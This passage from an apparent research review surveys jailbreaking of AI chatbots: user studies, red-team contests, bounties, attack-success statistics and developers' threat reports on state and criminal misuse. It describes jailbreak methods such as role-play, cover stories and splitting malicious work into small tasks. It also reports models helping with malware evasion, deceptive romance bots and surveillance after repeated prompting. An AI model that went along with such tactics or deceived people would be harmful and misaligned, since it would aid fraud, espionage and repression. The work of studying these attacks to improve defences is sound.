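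Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later relabelled these prompts by hand in *JailbreaksOverTime* because they considered the original labels inaccurate, so the count of 1,405 is only approximate. Shen and colleagues had relied largely on users' own tags, and had treated every prompt from a Reddit forum about jailbreaking as a likely jailbreak. They also had three people label a sample of 400 prompts. The three agreed almost perfectly, but this check did not correct the labels on the remaining prompts.

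Piet and colleagues also tested how quickly jailbreaks changed. They trained a detector on the first month of their data, from the beginning of 2023, and ran it on the following months. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% after nine months. It still caught most jailbreaks at the end of the year because most of them resembled older ones. The result depends partly on how they chose the jailbreaks. They drew many from a website where users voted on them, and picked the popular ones more often, so a new jailbreak that only a few people used would hardly have affected the score.

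Collections like these contain little evidence about motive. A universal jailbreak usually has a blank where the user puts a request, and where the blank was empty, Piet and colleagues filled it with harmful requests of their own. What the original users typed there is mostly unknown, and it was not necessarily dangerous. Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks with 13 kinds of forbidden request taken from OpenAI's usage policy. These included malware and hate speech, but also legal opinions, financial advice and health advice, so someone who used a jailbreak in 2023 could have been asking a legal question about a lease.

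### What people typed into chatbots

Logs of real conversations contain the requests that users made. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian combined six public datasets containing 2.2 million conversations in total. Almost 90% came from two collections of everyday chats, LMSYS and WildChat. The rest included conversations that users had chosen to share online and records from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

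Creo and colleagues had too many conversations to read, so they used software that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They classed a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's side did. They counted everything else as normal. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones, together about 5% of the conversations.

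They then measured how complicated the users' messages were in a sample of about 104,000 conversations. Their measures included length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and how predictable the text was to a small language model. The so-called jailbreaks hardly differed from normal conversations. The largest of the 36 differences was in length. A random message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a random message from a normal conversation about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference in length.

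Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how sophisticated ordinary people's attacks can be, and that the idea of an endless arms race is therefore mistaken. This goes further than their evidence, because their definition of a jailbreak ignores what the user meant to do. A conversation in which someone swears at a chatbot and gets a polite answer counts as an unsuccessful jailbreak, while one in which someone politely asks how to make a weapon and the model explains probably counts as normal. Many of the conversations they call jailbreaks may contain no trick, which would explain why they look like ordinary chat.

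Jailbreak prompts shared online look different from the prompts in the chat logs. Shen and colleagues found that the shared jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of other shared prompts. Both results can be true, since Shen and colleagues studied purpose-built jailbreaks, while the log result covers any exchange with toxic language in it. The logs fit the prediction that most people will make a plain request before they try anything ingenious, but they don't show how far a determined attacker could go.

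### Fewer harmful answers, but no fewer attempts

Creo and colleagues could track toxicity over time only in WildChat, the one large dataset with dates covering a long period. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, but that of the models' answers fell in June 2023 and stayed lower, apart from a slight rise in the last month. The researchers attribute both the fall and the rise to new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

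Shen and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they tried shared jailbreaks on different versions of ChatGPT. On a version from March 2023, the jailbreaks worked 69% of the time on average. On the November version, about 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time. But the most effective jailbreaks still worked 48% of the time on the November version, and changing a tenth of their words raised that to 86%.

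If the chance of success fell, fewer attacks should have been worth trying, yet users kept sending toxic messages at about the same rate. They may have kept trying because a request that takes ten seconds to type can seem worth sending even if it rarely works. People who gave up may also have left the site and been replaced by newcomers, which a monthly average would not show. Or many of these users may never have been trying to get past a safeguard, so better safeguards gave them no reason to change.

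### Stories and erotica in the logs

Some of these users may have been writing fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that over a third involved writing fiction. Users were especially drawn to erotica and fan fiction (new stories about existing characters). Although this study is newer, its conversations are largely the same ones that Creo and colleagues used, so it is not evidence of more recent behavior.

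Explicit stories are likely to score as toxic in both the user's messages and the model's replies, so Creo and colleagues' method would class them as successful jailbreaks even if the user simply asked and the model agreed. Some of these users did break the rules, since pornography was on the list of forbidden uses that Shen and colleagues took from OpenAI's policy. Some probably used a jailbreak to do it, but few would have wanted to hurt anyone. Creo and colleagues looked for attacks in WildChat, the same collection of chats that Piet and colleagues used as their source of benign requests.

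A small number of heavy users produced much of the fiction. One of them asked for versions of a story about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s in more than 30 conversations. Counting conversations gives this person more than 30 times the weight of someone who came once. WildChat's users also had to agree to let researchers record and publish their chats, which would have kept away some people with something to hide. Others may have come because they did not care who read their requests.

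People can also use chatbots differently from how they discuss them in public. *Me and My Bot* (2026) covers posts in Reddit communities about AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships with these chatbots were about sexual role-play, while companionship and romance each came up about six times as often. This may be partly because some of the forums ban explicit material, or because people would rather not discuss it with strangers. The users and products differ from those in WildChat, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But someone relying on forum posts could easily underestimate how much people use chatbots for sex. Forums may, by contrast, overrepresent elaborate or funny jailbreaks, since these make better posts than a reworded question.

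### How much jailbreaking is harmless

None of these researchers measured what share of jailbreaking is harmless in intent. The survey comes closest, with about 47% of those who had tried jailbreaking saying they only wanted to have fun or test limits. If everyone who wanted information also had an innocent use for it, the harmless share would be close to 100%. The range is wide because the survey didn't ask what information people wanted.

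The share who mean no harm could be below 47%, because people can do harm for fun, such as by getting a model to write abuse about a classmate. Some respondents may also have chosen a more flattering motive than their real one. But innocent reasons for wanting refused information are common. Someone may be writing fiction, be curious, or have asked a harmless question that a safeguard wrongly blocked. A clear majority of the people who try to get round refusals probably mean no harm, but a more exact figure, such as 80% or 95%, would be a guess.

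That estimate is a share of people, and the share of attempts could be very different. Suppose that 1,000 people jailbreak a chatbot in a year. Of these, 990 are curious and try three times each, and ten want to commit fraud and try 300 times each. The curious make 2,970 attempts and the fraudsters make 3,000. Then 99% of jailbreakers would be harmless, but slightly more than half of the attempts would come from fraudsters. Surveys measure the share of people and logs measure something closer to the share of attempts, so a provider should not use one to estimate the other.

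Grosse and Ebert suggest that providers may not need to defend strictly against all of this. In some cases, they write, a provider could offer a kind of experimental mode with looser limits and tell users about it. This would suit novelists and others whose requests are harmless but sound bad, though it would do less for people who enjoy beating a filter. It might also make the remaining jailbreaks easier to interpret, because fewer would come from people with an innocent reason.

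## Experiments and competitions on how much effort an attack takes

Surveys and chat logs show that many people try to get round refusals, but contain little evidence of how much work it takes to succeed. Researchers can measure this by giving people a target and recording how long they spend and how often they succeed. The time spent makes up most of C, the cost of trying in the formula for when an attack is worthwhile, and the success rate is an estimate of p.

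### Beginners and students

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get a fake news story out of its GPT-3.5 model. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten, and the researchers classed them as novices and the rest as experts. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card at the end.

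Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Many then made small changes to the request, which also failed. Role-play or a disguised purpose worked better, and some novices came up with these without having seen any examples. Everyone who tried one kind of disguise got at least one detailed answer.

The scores in Yu and colleagues' study show that expertise helped. Experts more often got the most detailed answers, and some novices got only refusals. The paper nevertheless concludes that users often succeeded regardless of their expertise. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. This made no statistically significant difference, but with 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

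Failures were common. The researchers later fed 766 failed attempts from the study, more than eight per participant, to a program that automatically reworded them and turned 729 into prompts that worked. An attacker could therefore automate much of the work against a model like GPT-3.5.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included obtaining harmful information, provoking biased statements and extracting a secret word that the model was instructed to hide. The students produced 1,364 conversations with about three adversarial prompts in each, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded, or about one for every half-hour of a student's time.

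| Family of technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
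| Ready-made automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |

"Data poisoning" here means misleading the model during a conversation, rather than the usual sense of tampering with its training data. The rows overlap because many conversations combined several families. Impersonation and fiction, which includes role-play, appeared in 51% of all conversations.

These rates are a weak guide to which family of techniques works best. Encoding succeeded three percentage points more often than no technique, a difference of only about four successes in 139 conversations. The students also chose which techniques to use on each task. On one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, 48% of attempts succeeded, so any family that students favoured for that task would look more effective than it is.

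The ready-made attacks, which other researchers had found by automatic search, did best. The students only had to copy them, so C is close to zero for somebody who can reuse such an attack.

### Bounties on a defended system

GPT-3.5 is now an old model and Minerva is a small one. Attackers have needed far more time against systems built to resist attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users send and what the main model answers, and block forbidden content. In these tests, the forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

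Anthropic began with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. It gave independent jailbreakers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing power, so it might not have been practical to offer to customers.

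After reducing both problems, Anthropic held a public demo for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to supply part of one answer and adapt the jailbreak for some questions. The four received $55,000 in total.

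The count of 339 participants may leave out the least successful attackers. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count apparently excludes anyone who failed that question. Including them would raise the total effort and lower the share of people who succeeded.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. The demo was harder in another respect, because a real attacker may need only one answer.

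Anthropic later held another bounty for unreleased classifiers. Its standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks of models already in use, partly to test the company's monitoring, which the demo left out. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues) presented a more efficient successor to the original classifiers. The new system's attackers included participants recruited through the bounty platform HackerOne, AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI.

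### Hours of expert time

Specialists can be much faster than a crowd. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its researchers found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. They also timed themselves on two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took ten minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

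Those two models don't show that all AI systems became 40 times harder to jailbreak in six months, because biological misuse is among the subjects that companies defend best. On other subjects AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily, and sometimes a model answered a malicious request without one. The time needed also differs between providers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker puts it at about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

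More recent results on hacking are also measured in hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as the company's strongest, but AISI developed a universal jailbreak for them in six hours, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. According to Penligent, OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

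AISI's seven hours and the demo's 3,700 hours come from different systems and also measure different things. AISI counted the time of specialists who attack AI systems for a living. Anthropic added up the time of everyone who took part, an average of about 11 hours each. Most participants failed, and many must have repeated one another's mistakes.

A jailbroken model can be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 28 jailbreaks reduced the test performance of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but reduced that of the stronger Opus 4.6, at maximum effort, by only 7.7%.

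Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested an automated attack on the company's classifiers. A single run produced 135 reusable pieces of text. When these were added, the classifiers failed to block 92% to 100% of exchanges about 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the Claude model. Someone with the skill to set up such an attack could replace much of the manual work with computing. But the program has to learn from repeated queries, which gives the provider a chance to notice and ban the account.

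### Competitions on attacking agents

Some competitions focus on agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. Agents are the main targets of prompt injection. HackAPrompt, an early public contest, collected 600,000 adversarial prompts, according to Giarrusso and colleagues. AISI and the security company Gray Swan later collaborated on research based on a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge.

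AISI compared how often a selection of attacks from this challenge succeeded against different models with those models' scores on a standard test of ability. Differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so switching an assistant to a more capable model will not necessarily make it harder to attack. The result might be different if people developed new attacks against each model, because attacks selected from a competition may suit some models better than others.

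The success rates in these contests probably overstate p for a stranger who plants text on a web page. A contestant knows there is an agent to attack and can adjust the attack after a failure. The stranger has to wait for an assistant to read the page and may never learn what happened. But one planted text can reach many assistants, so the stranger incurs C once for many attempts.

### What a bounty says about the price of a jailbreak

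Anthropic offered rewards of $15,000 and $20,000 for a universal jailbreak, close to the $10,000 cost of finding one in the cost model's invented example. But the reward a developer offers can be very different from what the work costs.

The demo shows that prize money can be far less than the value of the work. Anthropic announced $30,000 in prizes in advance, or about $8 for each hour that participants spent, and eventually paid $55,000, or about $15 an hour. Few people with the necessary skills would work for that, so many participants probably enjoyed the challenge or wanted recognition, like the enthusiasts in the interviews. If their time was worth $50 an hour, Anthropic got $185,000 worth of labour. A criminal who had to pay for the same work could not expect people to do it for so little.

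Someone who could hire a specialist might pay much less. At $200 an hour, AISI's seven hours would cost $1,400. In the cost model's example, a universal jailbreak was worth an extra $250 a task, so it would pay for itself after six tasks instead of 40. These hourly rates are invented too, but they show that estimates of C can differ a hundredfold depending on whose hours they include.

Bounties also don't reflect some of the risks a criminal takes. Participants have permission, so they don't risk arrest, and in the demo they didn't risk a ban either. But a bounty may require more than a criminal needs. Somebody who wants one piece of malware can use a jailbreak that works once, while Anthropic paid its top prize only for a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

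Someone who finds a universal jailbreak also has to choose between claiming the reward and keeping the jailbreak, because the developer will fix the weakness once it is reported. A finder who wants to keep using or selling the jailbreak may therefore turn down a reward well above what the jailbreak cost to find. An unclaimed bounty may mean that nobody found a jailbreak, or that somebody did and thought it was worth more than the prize.

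### How small chances add up

Many safeguards block nearly every attempt, but an attacker can try again. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For any chance of success p and number of attempts K, the formula is

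1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and 299 for a 95% chance. Participants in Anthropic's demo averaged about 80 chats an hour, and at that rate 100 attempts take an hour and a quarter.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. When they made each request once, the model refused all 50. They then made each request 100 times in the same words, which can produce different answers because a model chooses its words partly at random. According to their stricter judge, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

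If every request had the same chance of getting a harmful answer on every attempt, this result would imply a chance of about 0.7% per attempt. But it would also fit a model that sometimes answers half of the requests and never answers the rest. Another 100 attempts would help distinguish these cases, because the share of requests with a harmful answer should rise to about 75% if all requests have the same chance, and stay at about half if the rest are never answered.

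Repeated attempts can all fail for the same reason. A filter that blocks a request because of its subject will probably block it again. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time on 2% of requests and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but someone with a randomly chosen request has only a 2% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

Bans also break the assumption, because they stop an attacker from making all 100 attempts. If each failure carries a 5% risk of losing the account, an attacker with one account has about a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban.

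| | One attempt | Up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 1% | 63% |
| The same, with a 5% risk of a ban after each failure | 1% | 17% |
| Jailbreak works half the time on 2% of requests, never on the rest | 1% | 2% |

A banned attacker can open another account. In this example, an attacker would need six accounts on average to succeed, so if each costs $10, the five replacements add about $50 to the price of the attack. Bans would deter far more people if every new account required a verified identity.

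Attackers also learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. This may be why all four winners of Anthropic's demo finished in the last two days. For prompt injections, the formula can overestimate the chance of success. A text that 100 assistants read gets 100 attempts, but if all the assistants use the same model, it may fail with all of them for the same reason.

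### Disagreements over what counts as success

An attack's success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models and used three automatic judges. The first counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and it was the strictest of the three in the repetition test.

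The three counts differed most for attacks that translate a request into a language rare in the model's training data. Out of 150 cases, the phrase check counted 144 successes, the classifier 94 and the language model four. The researchers read 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These contained no refusal but would have been useless to an attacker.

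No judge was always the strictest. For attacks based on persuasion, the language model counted 79 successes out of 150 and the classifier counted 10. Nguyen and colleagues point out that finding out which judge is wrong would require reliable labels for individual answers.

A ranking of attacks means little unless each had a similar number of attempts, because that number can change which attack looks best. In the original test on one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request beat one based on fiction by 32 percentage points. When the researchers let the fiction attack produce five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from 25 to five, the fiction attack won by 50 points.

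Repeating an attack also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of mislabeling at least one of 100 such answers. The stricter judge's result for Llama 2 may include some of these false successes, since the answers included incoherent and irrelevant text.

Anthropic's classifier tests used a more demanding standard. The full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), includes instructions for a grader that compares an answer with a list of topics a complete answer should cover. The answer has to cover a minimum number of them, and the grader also assesses its technical depth and whether someone could act on it. In the demo, the grader still refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that 0.26% would have had a different result if graded again.

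In June 2026, a disagreement of this kind took one of the leading AI models offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the American government restricted foreign access to the model on 12 June. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presents the safeguards as having failed almost at once.

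Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor bypass. The company says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic also disputed another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some of that researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information.

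Both descriptions of the Amazon case can be right. The researchers needed only days to get the model to do something its safeguards were meant to block. But if a weaker model with fewer restrictions would do the same work, the bypass was of little use to a criminal. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, since it wanted the restrictions lifted. It says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

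Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Expert testers had continued to look for one, but the model had been public for only about three days. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. An attacker who tries many times could still get a response through, though Anthropic says it wouldn't be detailed enough to help them. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

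After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks of this kind from 0 to 4. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. These criteria correspond roughly to the terms of the cost model. The added capability is part of V, the number of tasks determines how often the attacker can reuse the jailbreak, and ease of use and ease of discovery affect C.

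A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have received a high rating if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw.

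## Developers' reports on the people they caught

People who enter a bounty or competition have permission to attack. Outsiders learn about the criminals, spies and others who attack without permission mostly from threat reports by the companies whose models these people used.

### How a case gets into a threat report

Many cases start when a company's automated safeguards flag an account, and others start with a tip. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT after being banned, which led Anthropic to an account producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50.

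Investigators then look for other accounts with the same internet addresses, templates or habits, and try to work out who is behind them. Users sometimes make this easy. Iranian propagandists used VPNs to hide their location when using Claude, but then told it their employers and roles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions scam workers in Cambodia who revealed their work, for instance by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes Iranian state hackers who asked Gemini, Google's model, for help with a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key.

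When an AI company catches people misusing its system, it bans their accounts, often shares identifying details with other companies or the authorities, and uses the case to improve its safeguards. It may also publish a report. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in about 20 months (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025).

A company can't report misuse it didn't detect, and it can say little about users it didn't identify. Careful users are probably harder to identify than people who announce their occupation, so the reports may make misusers look more careless than they are. Anthropic also prefers to report notable or new cases, which leaves out routine ones.

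### A year of accounts banned for hacking

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, provide the closest thing to a sample. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail about the user's activity to classify it, rather than drawing them at random, so an account banned after a single suspicious request would probably have been left out.

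For each account, they wrote a summary and matched the activities in it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques that the American organisation MITRE maintains. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading a victim's defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
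| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

The malware figure represents 560 accounts. The category is broad and includes tools for automating large numbers of accounts as well as programs that attack a computer. Most of these people used Claude to prepare for an attack, and only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. Yet 80% of the whole group misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run commands as well as write them, so many had a tool that could do more than Anthropic saw them use it for.

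Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Somebody who built working malware could score highly without any known victim, so a high score marks a case that should worry defenders, whether or not it caused damage.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The choice of accounts could also have contributed if investigators had more detail about the later ones. People's use of Claude changed much less than their scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, while searches for user accounts inside a victim's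 network rose by 8.9% and development of attack tools fell by 12%. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but the two-thirds rise in the share of risky accounts is a poor estimate of how much.

The study's 832 accounts also amount to only about one for every 2,600 that Anthropic banned in 2025. On its transparency hub, Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). For the second half of 2025, *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page on No AI Lockout's campaign site about account bans, quotes Anthropic's figure as 1.45 million.

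Most of those bans may have had nothing to do with hacking. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* notes that Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms or using Claude from a country it does not serve. A ban also doesn't always represent one person. Someone in rural Bangladesh who used Claude to mass-produce fake news in Bengali rotated through 29 accounts. In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. To estimate what share of users misuse Claude, a researcher would need the reason for each ban, the number of people behind the accounts and the total number of users.

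### Spies who automated their repairs

The individual cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report contain more about motive than a list of techniques does. One case involves GTG-20006, Anthropic's label for what appears to be a Russian state espionage group. The company considers its evidence consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known team of Russian hackers.

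The group wanted information about Ukraine's government and armed forces, and about military drones. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used the networks to offer guests malware.

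AI helped at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most unusually, AI agents ran a repair loop in which they checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Attackers normally have to spend time and money on new tools once defenders recognise the old ones. In the cost model, the loop cuts this part of C to little more than the price of computing. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could now rebuild their tools faster than defenders learn to detect them, "at least in theory".

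People still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions. The group would presumably have been spying on Ukraine without AI, so the uplift Anthropic claims is mostly speed. Anthropic's account mentions no refusals and does not explain how the hackers got access to Claude. The case is therefore good evidence of what spies want from a model but not of how they get past its safeguards.

### Extortion with help from the victim's own account

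ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless the companies pay. Anthropic found several clusters of accounts that it suspects belong to the collective's affiliates, and tracks them together as GTG-50014. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The same person ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police's.

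Another affiliate broke into a software company and used the company's systems to take data from about 200 customers. This attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In a separate attack, getting from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems took roughly three hours.

The affiliates often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out how the victim's systems were connected. Anthropic says the affiliates often may not have understood those systems themselves. When they found a victim's API keys for AI services, they switched their own work to those keys, and they used one stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

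Anthropic describes no refusals in this case either. An earlier extortionist did use a cover story, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). This person gave Claude Code a standing file of instructions, in which they claimed to be testing networks under official contracts. They may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, and Claude helped them decide how much to demand from each. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but these sums don't show how much the attacks earned.

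### Fraud that looked like role-play

The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps, GTG-15001, never needed to trick Claude into breaking a rule it could recognise. The studio instructed its 4,700 or more characters never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. An honest companion app might also tell a model to stay in character, but its customers, unlike the studio's, would know they were talking to a machine.

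The studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers and hired real people for what the model couldn't do, such as live video calls. It had about one real person for every three AI characters. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies to each message these workers received, and the worker tapped one. The studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio also designed some features of its apps to get them through review by Apple and Google.

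Claude's contribution to this scam was labour. If a person needed 30 seconds to write each of the 2.36 million messages, about 250 people would have had to work full-time for two weeks to write them all. Some of the 25,000 users might have spotted the deception sooner if the messages had been worse, but Anthropic claims only that the scam was larger than an earlier dating scam it had found, not that it was a new kind of fraud.

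Scammers who use AI still have to find victims. In an operation that OpenAI named Date Bait, scammers who were very likely in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men who responded, and human workers then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. The workers' notes suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI considers the targeted advertisements a key reason that people responded.

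People also use chatbots to protect themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This ratio doesn't indicate how many scams there were.

### Surveillance and propaganda for governments

In Mali, a Claude subscriber helped build Lakana 360, a system for monitoring phones across the whole country. Anthropic believes the subscriber was a consultant in Bamako, the capital, who worked with the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. The subscriber also had Claude remove a warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number.

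Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce". Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with design, but the service still runs the finished system on its own computers with other models. A model's help can therefore remain useful after a ban, and a count of successful bans doesn't measure that.

A request for one part of a program can look reasonable even when the finished program does not. Claude refused requests from two Iranian security units to profile people or write propaganda, but it did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance tools. One of these tools was a browser extension that posed as a guide to prayer times and collected the identities of social media users. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a different Iranian operator, but was less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks and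 spread them over several sessions.

Repeated requests sometimes overcame a refusal. Claude refused to work on a weekly "stability maintenance" report for a user whom Anthropic links to Chinese police. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control, including by intercepting petitioners and monitoring communications. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked unevenly in these cases.

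A refusal may also fail to stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which led OpenAI to conclude that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. An organisation of that size can do without any particular chatbot, so the refusal may have made little difference.

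AI writing also doesn't guarantee an audience. A Russian-linked network used ChatGPT to write a batch of posts, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributes such differences largely to how popular the posting accounts were. Anthropic likewise found that material reached the largest real audiences when state broadcasters distributed it, as they had done before they used AI.

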